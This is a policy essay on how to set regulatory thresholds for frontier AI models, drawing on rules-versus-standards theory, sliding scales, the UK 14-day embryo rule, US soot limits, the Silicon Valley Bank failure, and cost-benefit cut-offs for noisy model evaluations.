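Economists of law ask when it is worth working out a limit in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards. A list of chemicals that nobody may pour into a river is a rule, while a ban on pouring "hazardous" chemicals is a standard, because a court will decide later which chemicals count. Rules take more work to write, since someone has to study the chemicals first, but standards take more work to apply, since each company has to guess what a court will decide and each court has to investigate.

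A rule takes work to write once but saves work every time someone uses it, so rules suit frequent behaviour. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of dry cleaners. Thousands of small shops dispose of the same fluids, so it would be wasteful for each to commission its own study. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, a rule may never save as much work as it took to write.

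Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rule for frontier models costs $20 million to write and $0.2 million to apply to each model, while a standard costs $2 million to write and $3 million to apply to each model. For n models, the rule costs 20 + 0.2n million dollars and the standard costs 2 + 3n million, so the rule is cheaper from the seventh model on. Because the technology changes quickly, n should include only the models that appear before the rule needs rewriting. If that happens after a year and five models, the standard costs $17 million and the rule $21 million. If the rule lasts for 15 models, it costs $23 million and the standard $47 million.

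Frontier training runs are few, costly and different from one another, which favours case-by-case standards. Spending a few million dollars to examine each model closely is also worthwhile, because a single bad decision could cause far greater harm.

One reply is that a standard may get its content too late to prevent harm, as when a court decides only after a catastrophe which precautions were reasonable. Kaplow notes that the comparison changes with licensing, where officials decide before the harm and the company gets a definite answer either way. Case-by-case approval before release would therefore solve the problem if officials could keep up. They would fall behind if a careful review took four months and companies launched new models every three months.

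Predictability is another advantage of rules. Kaplow argues that when people can easily find out what the law requires, they comply better and fewer of them give up harmless activities out of caution. A developer may have to commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run long before an official judges the result. Jeremy Waldron's *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* defends standards against this kind of objection, using an old Ohio law that required drivers to keep to a "reasonable" speed. Predictability probably matters less for frontier AI than for small businesses such as dry cleaners, because a handful of rich companies can afford specialist lawyers and can ask the regulator what it expects. Schuett and colleagues make the same assumption when they recommend starting with broad principles, supervising companies closely and adding more rules over time.

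Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. A regulator with few experts may be unable to challenge a company's claim that its model is reasonably safe, but checking a compute figure takes much less skill. A shortage of staff or independence is therefore a reason to want simple rules, even when regulators know too little about the technology to write detailed ones. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

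Rules can also change. Kaplow points out that legislatures often revise tax codes, and he rejects the idea that law changes more slowly in fields governed by rules than in those where courts apply a standard like negligence. Courts or officials building up precedents learn from one case at a time, while the government could commission a study immediately. For AI thresholds, Bommasani and colleagues recommend a procedure for replacing the metric as well as updating the number.

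### Rule worship

Even a regularly updated rule will sometimes produce the wrong result. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer uses the example of a restaurant that bans dogs so they won't annoy customers. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a quiet guide dog, and under-inclusive because it lets in a screaming child. A waiter who admitted every quiet dog would be applying the ban's purpose rather than the ban itself. For Schauer, following a rule means applying it even in some cases where it doesn't serve its purpose. That can be worthwhile if people who applied the purpose directly would make more mistakes, or worse ones.

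Joseph Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) describes how such a rule changes an official's reasoning. Raz imagines Ann, who has to decide late at night whether to make a complicated investment. She turns it down because she is too tired to trust her judgement, even though she hasn't found anything wrong with the investment. Her tiredness is an "exclusionary reason", a reason not to act on certain other reasons. If a model fails a legally required test, the official has a reason to withhold it and a reason to disregard the company's forecast of its benefits, which the legislature considered when it wrote the rule. The exclusion can have limits, so an official who has to ignore sales forecasts might still be free to consider a war.

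In 1956 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued that it is irrational for someone who cares about consequences to obey a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good. He called this "rule-worship". David Lyons developed a related objection in 1965. If a rule is justified by its consequences, then whenever breaking it would do more good, adding an exception for that kind of case would improve it. After enough exceptions, following the rule would mean doing whatever has the best consequences in each case.

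Whether exceptions would improve the rule depends on how well officials can recognise harmless models. Suppose 100 models exceed a limit. Ten are harmless, and releasing them would bring $4 billion each. Releasing any of the other 90 would cause a net loss of $2 billion. An official who made no mistakes would gain $40 billion by allowing exceptions. An official who judged 80% of each group correctly would release eight harmless models and 18 dangerous ones, gaining $32 billion but losing $36 billion, which is worse than allowing no exceptions.

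Exceptions are worth allowing only if the official is right at least about 82% of the time. If he is right 90% of the time, refusing to make them would cost $18 billion. Smart's objection is therefore correct about an official who knows that the rule is wrong in the case before him, but Smart accepted that people should follow rules when they are short of time or likely to be biased. Bias is a serious concern here because companies would pay skilled people to argue for exceptions, often with nobody paid to argue against them. A legislature could deal with the most obvious mistakes by letting someone other than the official suspend the rule, such as a minister who has to explain the decision publicly.

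### Laws that rise with the risk

Besides drawing a line or relying on judgement, a law can impose duties that grow with the risk. Kolber calls a law "smooth" if gradual changes in a person's conduct lead to gradual changes in their legal treatment, and "bumpy" if a small change in conduct sometimes has a dramatic effect and sometimes none. Under the old American law of contributory negligence, accident victims who were even slightly at fault could lose all their compensation. Most states now reduce compensation in proportion to the victim's share of the fault, so a jury's small error in judging that share changes the compensation only slightly.

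Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, points out that whether a law's consequences change gradually or suddenly is separate from whether the law is a precise rule or a vague standard. A precise tax formula can raise the amount owed gradually, and a vague duty to take reasonable care can impose full liability on someone who falls just short of it. The law could therefore be predictable for developers without a sudden jump in their duties.

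Jumps also distort behaviour. The online essay *Brackets are a bad way to regulate* uses the example of US cocaine trafficking law, where the minimum sentence goes from nothing to five years at 500 grams and to ten years at five kilograms. A trafficker with 500 grams can add several kilograms without raising the minimum. In tax law, people rearrange their affairs to stay on the right side of a line. *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (Fox and Goldin, 2020) argues that sliding scales are often practical and work better.

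Suppose one AI law requires $5 million of outside testing for every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Another requires testing that costs 5 × log10(C/10^24) million dollars, where C is the model's training compute in FLOP. Under the second law, required spending rises by $5 million for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Stepped law ($ million) | Sliding scale ($ million) |
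|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 × 10^24 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 10^26 | 5 | 10 |

A developer who cut a training run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP would save $5 million under the stepped law but only about $0.4 million under the sliding scale. An official who overestimated a model's compute by 10% would overcharge the developer by at most $0.2 million on the scale, compared with $5 million near the step. The scale still starts at an exact number, but crossing it makes little difference because the duty there is close to zero. The disadvantage is that developers whose training runs use between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP now have to pay, and they may be small companies with models that pose little danger.

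A regulator could also grade other duties, such as how much insurance a developer must hold or how many customers may use a model in its first months. But some decisions are all-or-nothing, such as publishing a model for anyone to copy, which a developer cannot partly undo. Security that stops most thieves may do little good if one other thief can steal the whole model. Kolber himself accepts a sharp line where ease of use matters most, as when police officers must know whether they need a warrant for an arrest.

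A sliding scale also needs a single quantity to measure. Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, argue that judges usually can't rank borderline cases. They use Endicott's example of whether 1,000 people scattered across Hyde Park are more or less of a crowd than six angry people shouting outside a government building. There is no good answer, because a crowd depends on both numbers and density. AI models are similarly hard to rank by danger. One might be better at finding software flaws and another at planning biological experiments, and no formula for combining the two abilities would satisfy everyone.

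Katz and Sandroni also imagine a committee with about six jobs to fill and 100 candidates. The members agree on three to hire and 90 to reject, but disagree about the other seven. Hiring three or ten is easy to defend, but any number in between requires a disputed ranking of the seven. A regulator with several teams of testers could likewise restrict the models that every team considers dangerous, or those that any team does. Either rule would be easier to justify than a finely graded danger score, which would have to rank the models the teams disagree about. Ranking is less of a problem for a scale based on compute, because compute does put models in order, though it measures danger only roughly.

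Developers might also stop crowding just below a limit if they didn't know exactly where it was. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* argues that an uncertain standard can break up this bunching. But Kaplow warns that when liability is all or nothing, uncertainty tends to make people too careful. An uncertain limit also gives up the predictability that was a main reason for having one.

The best design probably uses both methods. The amount of testing could increase smoothly with compute, which is a rough measure but adequate where small errors do little harm. The test results could then determine how many customers get access at first, with separate scales for cyber and biological dangers so that nobody has to combine them. Publishing a model for anyone to copy would still need a fixed limit, because that decision is all-or-nothing and can't be reversed.

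## Fixed limits in embryo research, air quality and banking

British law has set a 14-day limit on embryo research since 1990. The United States has national limits on soot in the air, and it supervises banks more strictly once their assets pass a fixed size. Embryo age, soot levels and bank assets all increase gradually, but each limit is set at a single point. Powerful groups have tried to move all three limits, with very different results.

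### The 14-day rule

In the early 1980s, a British government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock had to recommend how long scientists could keep human embryos alive in a laboratory. Many people think an embryo deserves more protection as it develops, but they disagree about how much and from when. Witnesses suggested very different limits to the committee. Its *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) accepted that development is continuous and that no stage matters more than another, but concluded that, to calm public anxiety, "some precise decision must be taken".

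| Limit | Who wanted it, or why |
|---|---|
| No research | People who give an embryo the same status as a child |
| About 13 days | The Medical Research Council and others, who favoured the end of implantation in the womb |
| 14 days | The British Medical Association |
| 17 days | The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, because early neural development begins then |
| About 20 days | Utilitarians, who wanted to stop a few days before the neural tube begins to close |

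The committee recommended a limit of 14 days, with criminal penalties for exceeding it, although three of its members opposed embryo research altogether. Its main biological reason was the primitive streak, a heap of cells that appears at one end of the embryonic disc after about 15 days. An embryo can become identical twins if two streaks form in the disc, but it cannot do so after this stage. The committee therefore treated the streak as the beginning of an individual's development. The limit also roughly suited those who wanted research to stop at the end of implantation.

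Warnock preferred a number of days to a stage of development because scientists could apply it consistently and inspectors could check it, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*. She said that "everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*). She denied having chosen the number arbitrarily. A US government report had already suggested it in 1979 (Baker Institute, *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*).

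The 1990 Act forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and it treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, whatever the embryo looks like. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics therefore considers "primitive streak rule" the more accurate name for the 14-day rule. This is a good way to write a limit, because scientists know when to stop and later legislators can see why the limit was set at day 14.

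The biological reason has critics. A commentary from the same trust, *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos*, calls twinning an odd basis for the rule, since no embryo in a research laboratory will become even one person. It adds that many people support the limit because they wrongly believe the streak is the start of the nervous system. The European Institute of Bioethics describes the rule as a compromise that satisfied neither those who wanted a total ban nor those who wanted no restrictions. These are fair objections to the claim that biology dictated 14 days. But for decades the choice between 14 and 17 days made little practical difference, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week.

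That changed in 2016, when teams at Cambridge University and Rockefeller University in New York grew human embryos for 12 or 13 days. They ended the experiments because of the limit, which was now holding back research. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped research beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work, without proposing a new limit. Robin Lovell-Badge, who led the revision, said that many congenital disorders probably begin between days 14 and 28, according to 444's *Egy nemzetközi tudóscsoport új irányelveivel évtizedes akadály hárulhat el az őssejtkutatás elől* (2021). His colleague Kathy Niakan said the change did not give scientists permission to go ahead and that they would need broad public support first. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society objected that the guidelines no longer said when scientists must stop.

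Her objection doesn't apply to the British proposal, which has a limit of its own. In late 2024 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator that Warnock's committee had called for, recommended letting researchers apply case by case to grow embryos for up to 28 days. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024) reports that the HFEA hoped for insights into miscarriage and congenital disease, and that Parliament would have to remove or change the reference to the primitive streak. Supporters of 28 days point out that scientists can study later stages using tissue from terminated pregnancies.

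The reasons for 28 days are therefore mostly about the benefits of research, whereas the reasons for 14 were about the embryo. This makes 28 days harder to defend to anyone who cares about the embryo's development. The Warnock committee heard that scientists can identify the beginnings of the central nervous system earlier than that, at 22 or 23 days. Some of the people who wanted a looser limit in 1984 would have rejected 28 days. Case-by-case approval partly addresses this concern, since the regulator could refuse a project that didn't need the extra time.

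The law has not changed. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government had no time for reform in the current session (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the same debate Baroness Deech, a former head of the HFEA, suggested letting ministers extend the limit through secondary legislation, which would be quicker than a new Act. The Nuffield Council has been reviewing the rule and planned to publish its conclusions in autumn 2026. Its *Public dialogue* (2026) page, updated on 3 December, still describes the rule's future as an open question.

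### Air pollutants with no safe level

The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on common pollutants at levels that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". This level is hard to set for fine particles, or PM2.5, which are small enough to lodge deep in the lungs, because researchers have not found a concentration below which they are harmless. Any limit above zero therefore allows some harm, but a limit of zero would be impossible to meet because wildfires and dust also produce particles.

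In 1997 the EPA limited the annual average concentration of fine particles to 15 micrograms per cubic metre and tightened its limit for ozone. Trucking companies and other businesses sued over both limits, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for them in 1999. The EPA had argued that harm at lower concentrations was less certain and less severe. The judges replied that this was true of every concentration above zero, so the same reasoning could support almost any limit. They thought Congress had given the agency unconstitutional power unless it could explain how much harm was too much.

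The Supreme Court disagreed in Whitman v. American Trucking Associations (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Act requires limits neither stricter nor looser than necessary to protect health, and that Congress could leave that judgement to the agency. The Court also held that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets a limit, although a group of economists including Kenneth Arrow had urged the Court to allow this. States can still consider cost when deciding how to meet the limit.

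Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, added that the Act does not require the EPA to remove every risk at any price. He reasoned that people call many things safe that carry some risk, and that the agency can consider which risks they accept in ordinary life. This explains why the limit need not be zero, but not how to set it. In 2004 the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Gary Marchant criticized the EPA for repeatedly presenting its choices as if science had determined them, and so never properly explaining how much risk it would accept.

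In practice the EPA has mostly set the limit near or a little below the average pollution levels in the cities and counties where large studies have found extra deaths. Below those levels, it has less reason to be confident about how much harm remains. So the limit falls as researchers learn more about cleaner places. Manufacturers sued after the EPA lowered it to 12 in 2012, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the new limit. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that the challengers had not shown that the EPA "jumped the rails of reasonableness" (quoted in *U.S. Court of Appeals upholds standard to reduce soot, protect public health*).

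The next change was more political. In 2020, under President Trump, the EPA left the limit at 12. Under President Biden, it reconsidered the limit and in 2024 cut it to 9. Steven Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, reports that the agency's scientific advisers unanimously considered 12 inadequate. Most favoured a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11. There were therefore good scientific grounds for going below 12, but 9 was only one of the limits consistent with the advice.

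The EPA must estimate costs and benefits for a rule this large, even when it may not use them to choose the limit. It projected that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump EPA Bid to Abandon Biden Soot Pollution Rule*. At $10 million a life, preventing those deaths alone accounts for $45 billion in benefits. The agency put the cost that year at about $0.6 billion, so ignoring cost did not lead to an extravagant limit here. An official who maximised expected welfare would also have approved the cut, and then asked whether a limit of 8 would be better. The answer depends on whether particles remain as harmful at low concentrations as the EPA's calculation assumes.

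Industry's strongest practical complaint is that the new limit makes it harder to build factories. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has warned of "permitting gridlock", because a company that wants to build has to show that it won't push local air over the limit. Where the air already contains 8.5 micrograms, the new limit leaves room for only another 0.5, compared with 3.5 under the old one.

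After Trump returned to office, the EPA stopped defending the limit and, in late 2025, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike it down. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* explains that the agency made this request after the case had been argued, and that winning would have let it avoid the public procedure for changing a rule. Campaigners quoted in the Orlando Advocate's *Court Upholds Life-Saving National Soot Air Quality Standard* pointed out that the EPA had never disputed the science. According to The Climate Litigation Database's *Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), the agency instead argued that the 2024 rule exceeded its authority and that the EPA should have considered costs.

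The court unanimously refused in June 2026, in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Douglas Ginsburg, whom *A Trump Rollback Hits a Roadblock* describes as a libertarian and no friend of regulation, wrote the opinion. The Kentucky Attorney General has since asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The limit of 9 stands for now, although the EPA does not have to identify the areas that exceed it until 2027.

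The ruling could also help the limit's opponents, because the court held that the EPA can revise a limit early without the thorough review the Act requires every five years. Lawyers at Bracewell (2026) think this may make it easier for the current administration to reopen the limit. The administration would still have to give reasons that hold up in court, and a return to 12 would be hard to defend after the advisers' unanimous verdict.

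### Bank size and Silicon Valley Bank

The larger a bank is, the more damage its failure can do, but no particular size makes it dangerous. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to apply stricter rules to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies had to undergo stress tests, hold enough easily sold assets to survive heavy withdrawals, and plan for their own closure. The threshold triggered these duties, and a bank that accepted them could grow as large as it liked.

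Congress gave little reason for choosing $50 billion, and critics said the threshold treated ordinary regional lenders like global banks. Some regulators agreed. In 2014 Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor who led its work on bank regulation, suggested $100 billion might be a better threshold for stress tests. Banks lobbied hard for relief. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked a Senate committee in 2015 to raise the threshold and cited his bank's strong risk management.

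In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the bill would slightly increase the chance of a large bank failing. Congress let the Fed keep stricter rules for banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion if it saw a need, but in 2019 the Fed relaxed many of them over the dissent of one governor, Lael Brainard.

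Silicon Valley Bank then grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, as technology companies deposited money they had raised from investors. It put much of this into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Its assets of about $209 billion were more than four times the old threshold but below the new one. Two days later the government invoked an exception for risks to the whole financial system and protected every depositor, which was hard to reconcile with treating banks of this size as less dangerous.

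In April 2023, the Fed published its own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. He put most of the blame on the bank's managers and directors, who had failed to control basic risks. He also blamed the Fed's supervisors, who had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed but had not forced it to fix the problems. Finally, he blamed the weaker rules of 2018 and 2019, and a change in the Fed's culture that made supervisors less assertive. He estimated that under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

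Randal Quarles, who led the changes at the Fed, denied that they caused the failure. Banking groups read the review as evidence of poor supervision rather than weak rules. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, questioned having a single board member oversee the review and called for an independent one. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, also found that risky management was a cause and that supervisors were slow to act.

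Raising the threshold probably made the failure more likely, although it was not the main cause. The old rules would have exposed a shortage of liquid assets months before the run, when the managers still had time to correct it. But the critics have a good point about the final run. Customers withdrew or tried to withdraw $142 billion, more than four-fifths of the bank's deposits and far more than the monthly loss assumed in the liquidity rule. The Fed's stress tests in those years also modeled recessions with low interest rates, so they would have missed the bank's main weakness.

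This failure is also evidence against case-by-case decisions. Congress had left the treatment of banks this size to the Fed's judgement, and supervisors could see many of the problems, but they kept collecting evidence when they should have acted. A fixed rule with an automatic penalty might have done better if it measured the right thing. Size was a poor measure of this danger, because the bank was fragile due to its uninsured deposits, about 94% of the total, and its heavy investment in long-term bonds. The new rules also took effect too slowly for a bank that tripled in size in two years. They used average assets over four quarters and then allowed time to adjust, so the bank would not have faced its first Fed stress test until 2024.

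In July 2023 regulators proposed tougher capital rules for all banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The industry campaigned against them, and in September 2024 Barr announced a softer version that would exempt banks under $250 billion from most of the changes.

### Why some limits held and others moved

Evidence of harm best explains why the soot limit has fallen from 15 to 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter, as studies found deaths at lower concentrations. The timing of the changes depended more on elections. Evidence also supported some increase in the bank threshold, but Tarullo's suggestion would have doubled it, whereas Congress multiplied it by five. Nobody had to show that a bank with $200 billion in assets could fail without endangering others. Lobbying is the most likely explanation for the rest of the increase.

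The 14-day rule has held longest, partly because it restricted almost no research for its first quarter-century and partly because only Parliament can change it. Even Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, called it "a shining example" of science policy. The pressure to change it now comes mainly from scientists who want to do the research it prohibits. Like the banks, they have an interest in the outcome, but they have had to make their case to a regulator and the public before anything changes. If Parliament extends the limit, it will be because the limit now holds back more research rather than because of any discovery that embryos matter less.

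How easily a limit can be changed seems to depend on who may change it and what they must prove. The Clean Air Act requires regular reviews with outside scientific advice, and courts check the agency's reasons, so the EPA could not abandon its own limit just by changing its mind. The agency has also changed what it measures as it learned which particles did most harm. It limited all airborne particles in 1971, particles under 10 micrometres in 1987 and fine particles from 1997. So a regulator can revise both the number and the metric, as Bommasani and colleagues advise for AI, without giving up fixed limits.

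An AI regulator could copy the requirement to give reasons, but the EPA's timetable would be too slow. The EPA took 12 years to lower its soot limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, and AI models change substantially within months. The growth of Silicon Valley Bank is a closer comparison, since an AI developer could also pass a threshold and become dangerous while its new duties were still being phased in. Compute is also a less stable measure. A microgram of soot does as much damage now as in 1997, and an embryo reaches day 14 at the same stage as in 1984, but better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of compute. If nobody updates a compute threshold, the models below it will become steadily more capable.

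An AI regulator also has less evidence to support its threshold than the EPA has for its soot limit. The EPA can count deaths among millions of people who have breathed polluted air for years, but comparable data on AI catastrophes would exist only if the regulator had failed to prevent them. This lack of evidence will make lobbying harder to resist. Frontier AI companies have far more money at stake than embryo researchers do, and their lobbyists will probably press for a higher threshold, as the banks' lobbyists did.

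## Calculating where a limit should go

Warnock's committee, the EPA and Congress all chose their numbers by judgement, with varying help from the evidence. A regulator who maximises expected welfare but has only an imperfect test will also use a cut-off, and he can calculate exactly where it should be.

### The best cut-off for a noisy test

Suppose testers give each new model a danger score. The scores are noisy, as they are in real AI evaluations, so some safe models score high and some hazardous ones score low. If the official restricts a safe model, people lose some of its benefits. If he passes a hazardous one, they may suffer a disaster. Once he knows the score, he should restrict the model if

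(chance it is hazardous) × (cost of passing a hazardous model) > (chance it is safe) × (cost of restricting a safe model).

Both chances depend on the score and on p, the probability of hazard before the test. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more often hazardous models get a particular score than safe ones do. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, the odds of hazard after the test are p/(1 − p) times the likelihood ratio. So the official should restrict the model when

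likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of restricting a safe model / cost of passing a hazardous one).

The right-hand side is the same for every model with the same p and the same costs. If higher scores always have higher likelihood ratios, there is a single score above which he should restrict every model. He can calculate it once and apply it as a fixed limit.

For example, suppose scores are normally distributed around 0 for safe models and around 2 for hazardous ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio of hazardous to safe at score x is then e^(2x − 2). Assume also that restricting a safe model costs $1 billion and passing a hazardous one costs $200 billion.

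| Probability of hazard before the test | Cut-off score | Safe models restricted | Hazardous models passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.30 | 38% | 4% |
| 0.2% | 1.46 | 7% | 29% |

In both rows, the official restricts a model once its probability of hazard after the test exceeds 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. That probability is a break-even point like those in the release example, here converted into a test score.

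The right cut-off depends on p, which nobody knows. If the official assumes 0.2% and the true value is 2%, his cut-off costs $1.25 billion per model on average, compared with $0.55 billion for the right one. If he assumes 2% and the true value is 0.2%, his cut-off costs $0.4 billion per model, as much as releasing every model untested, compared with $0.19 billion for the right one. In this example, a cut-off that is too lenient is worse than one that is too strict.

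He can reduce the damage by choosing a cut-off in between. At a score of 0.73, his average cost is only about $83 million above the minimum whether p is 2% or 0.2%. Any other cut-off would exceed the minimum by more in at least one of these cases, so people whose estimates of the danger differ tenfold could reasonably settle on 0.73. A better test would also help. If hazardous models scored around 4 instead of 2, the best cut-offs for the two values of p would be 1.65 and 2.23, and either would let through at most 4% of hazardous models.

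### Precaution and innovation

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, uses this method, signal detection theory, to compare the two principles, which lobbyists usually treat as opposites. The innovation principle comes from a European industry group, which since 2013 has asked EU institutions to fully assess how any proposed rule would affect innovation. In their weak forms, both principles require regulators to account for the losses from wrongly stopping a technology as well as from wrongly allowing it.

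The weak forms then apply at opposite ends of the same calculation. If passing a hazardous model is costly enough, the best cut-off is so low that the official restricts nearly every model without waiting for better evidence. If restricting a safe model is costly enough, he releases nearly all of them. In between, he should wait and monitor. In the example with p at 2%, he would restrict 99.9% of safe models only if passing a hazardous one cost about 175,000 times as much as restricting a safe one. If restricting a safe model costs $1 billion, that is $175 trillion, or 17.5 million deaths at $10 million a life. A severe pandemic could cause a loss of that size, so very strict precaution can be consistent with ordinary calculation.

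Extreme versions of the precautionary principle and of its opposite are untenable when errors in either direction could be catastrophic. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate committee that risky activities should stop "until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". In a 2019 paper, the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argued that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits. Kaivanto shows that an official could follow either principle regardless of the evidence only by treating one kind of error as infinitely bad. Such an official would reject the slightest increase in risk whatever the benefit, or the slightest loss of innovation whatever the danger.

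The same analysis helps explain why the debate is so polarised. To someone who distrusts the test completely, every score has a likelihood ratio of 1, so only p and the costs matter. With the costs above, they should restrict every model if they think p is 2% and release every model if they think it is 0.2%. Two people who held those same values of p but trusted the test would disagree only about models that scored between 0.30 and 1.46.

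The official also has to specify the restriction before he can choose a cut-off. Kaivanto argues that regulators cannot decide whether a precaution is warranted until they specify it, because each precaution has its own costs. If a restriction worked equally well but cost a tenth as much when the model was safe, the cut-off at p = 0.2% would fall from 1.46 to 0.31. Extra monitoring should therefore be required at a much lower score than a ban.

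Kaivanto doubts that regulators can do this calculation for general-purpose models, since nobody can list all their uses. He therefore thinks that regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of limited size and length, suit particular applications of AI better than the underlying models. His objection applies equally to using the formula above on a general-purpose model. An official can simplify the problem by considering one danger and one response at a time, such as cyberattacks and a delay until the developer repairs its safeguards. But opposing interest groups would still dispute the costs, as Kaivanto acknowledges.

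### When a charge works better than a limit

Instead of setting a limit, the government could charge developers for the risk they create and let them decide how far to reduce it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out when each approach does better. If the government knew all the costs and benefits, it could get the same result with either, but firms' costs usually turn out higher or lower than officials expected. Firms under a fixed requirement must reduce risk by the same amount whatever it costs, while firms under a charge reduce it less when costs are high and more when costs are low.

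Suppose the government wants developers to test models for some months before release. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a charge over a fixed requirement is

s²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

Here s² is the variance of the unexpected part of the cost. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, or how much more each extra month costs than the one before. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each extra month of testing finds less than the last. A charge is better than a fixed requirement if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and worse if it is flatter.

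Suppose each month of testing costs $2 million more than the last, and the cost of a month is equally likely to be $4 million above or below expectations, so s² is 16. If each month's benefit is only $1 million less than the last, the charge is better by 16 × (−1 + 2)/8 = $2 million. When costs are high, the developer tests for two fewer months, and little is lost. If each month's benefit is $6 million less than the last, the formula gives 16 × (−6 + 2)/8 = −$8 million. Losing two months now does serious harm, so the government should require a fixed period.

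Weitzman's extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would be efficient, but too few planes might come. Ordering the required number of flights would waste some money but save the people.

AI resembles the rescue if its dangers rise steeply at some point and someone knows where that point is. If every 1% of extra compute adds the same danger, each 1% held back brings the same benefit, and a charge works better than a limit. But Weitzman also gives the example of a defence just strong enough to neutralise an opponent's offence, where a small change matters a great deal. A model that found software flaws slightly faster than defenders could repair them might cross a point like that.

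A jump in danger is a much weaker reason for a limit when the location of the jump is unknown. If the danger could jump anywhere between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, and each tenfold step were equally likely to contain the jump, stopping one step earlier would bring the same expected benefit everywhere in the range. This kind of uncertainty flattens the marginal-benefit curve, which in Weitzman's model favours a charge over a limit, even though defenders of fixed limits often appeal to uncertainty.

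Other features of the industry favour a limit. A charge works best with many independent firms, because those with low costs then do most of the testing, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Testing may also cost the most for the most capable models, which are probably the most dangerous. Under a charge, developers would then cut back on testing when it was most valuable. If the benefit of testing is about as uncertain as its cost, and the two have a correlation of 0.5, the charge's $2 million advantage in the example becomes a $2 million disadvantage.

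*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) reaches a stronger conclusion in favour of limits. In the model, a developer learns privately whether its technology is harmful, and always wants to develop it further than the regulator would. The regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn, so it looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result. That policy charges the developer an upfront fee, then allows development at no further charge up to a hard limit. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of development can perform arbitrarily badly. When harm takes the form of rare disasters, each period without one makes the developer slightly more confident, just enough to continue after the regulator would have stopped.

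This is a good argument for having a hard stop somewhere, but it assumes the worst possible way of learning, which makes it as pessimistic as maximin. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a regulator who is also learning should move the stop as its beliefs about safety change, which is another reason to employ people who understand the technology.

Charges for AI would also be hard to run. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) includes measurement problems and leakage among the pitfalls of such taxes. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) cites research in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only the taxes can overregulate and hold back innovation. Weitzman points out that a regulator needs exactly the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantity. He adds that checking whether a firm has met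 a standard can be much cheaper than continuously measuring its activity. That is probably true of AI, where it is easier to test whether a model can break into a particular system than to estimate the expected damage and bill the developer for it.

### Tolerable risk in other industries

Regulators in several older industries limit the risk of harm directly. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, so a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would average one every 20 years.

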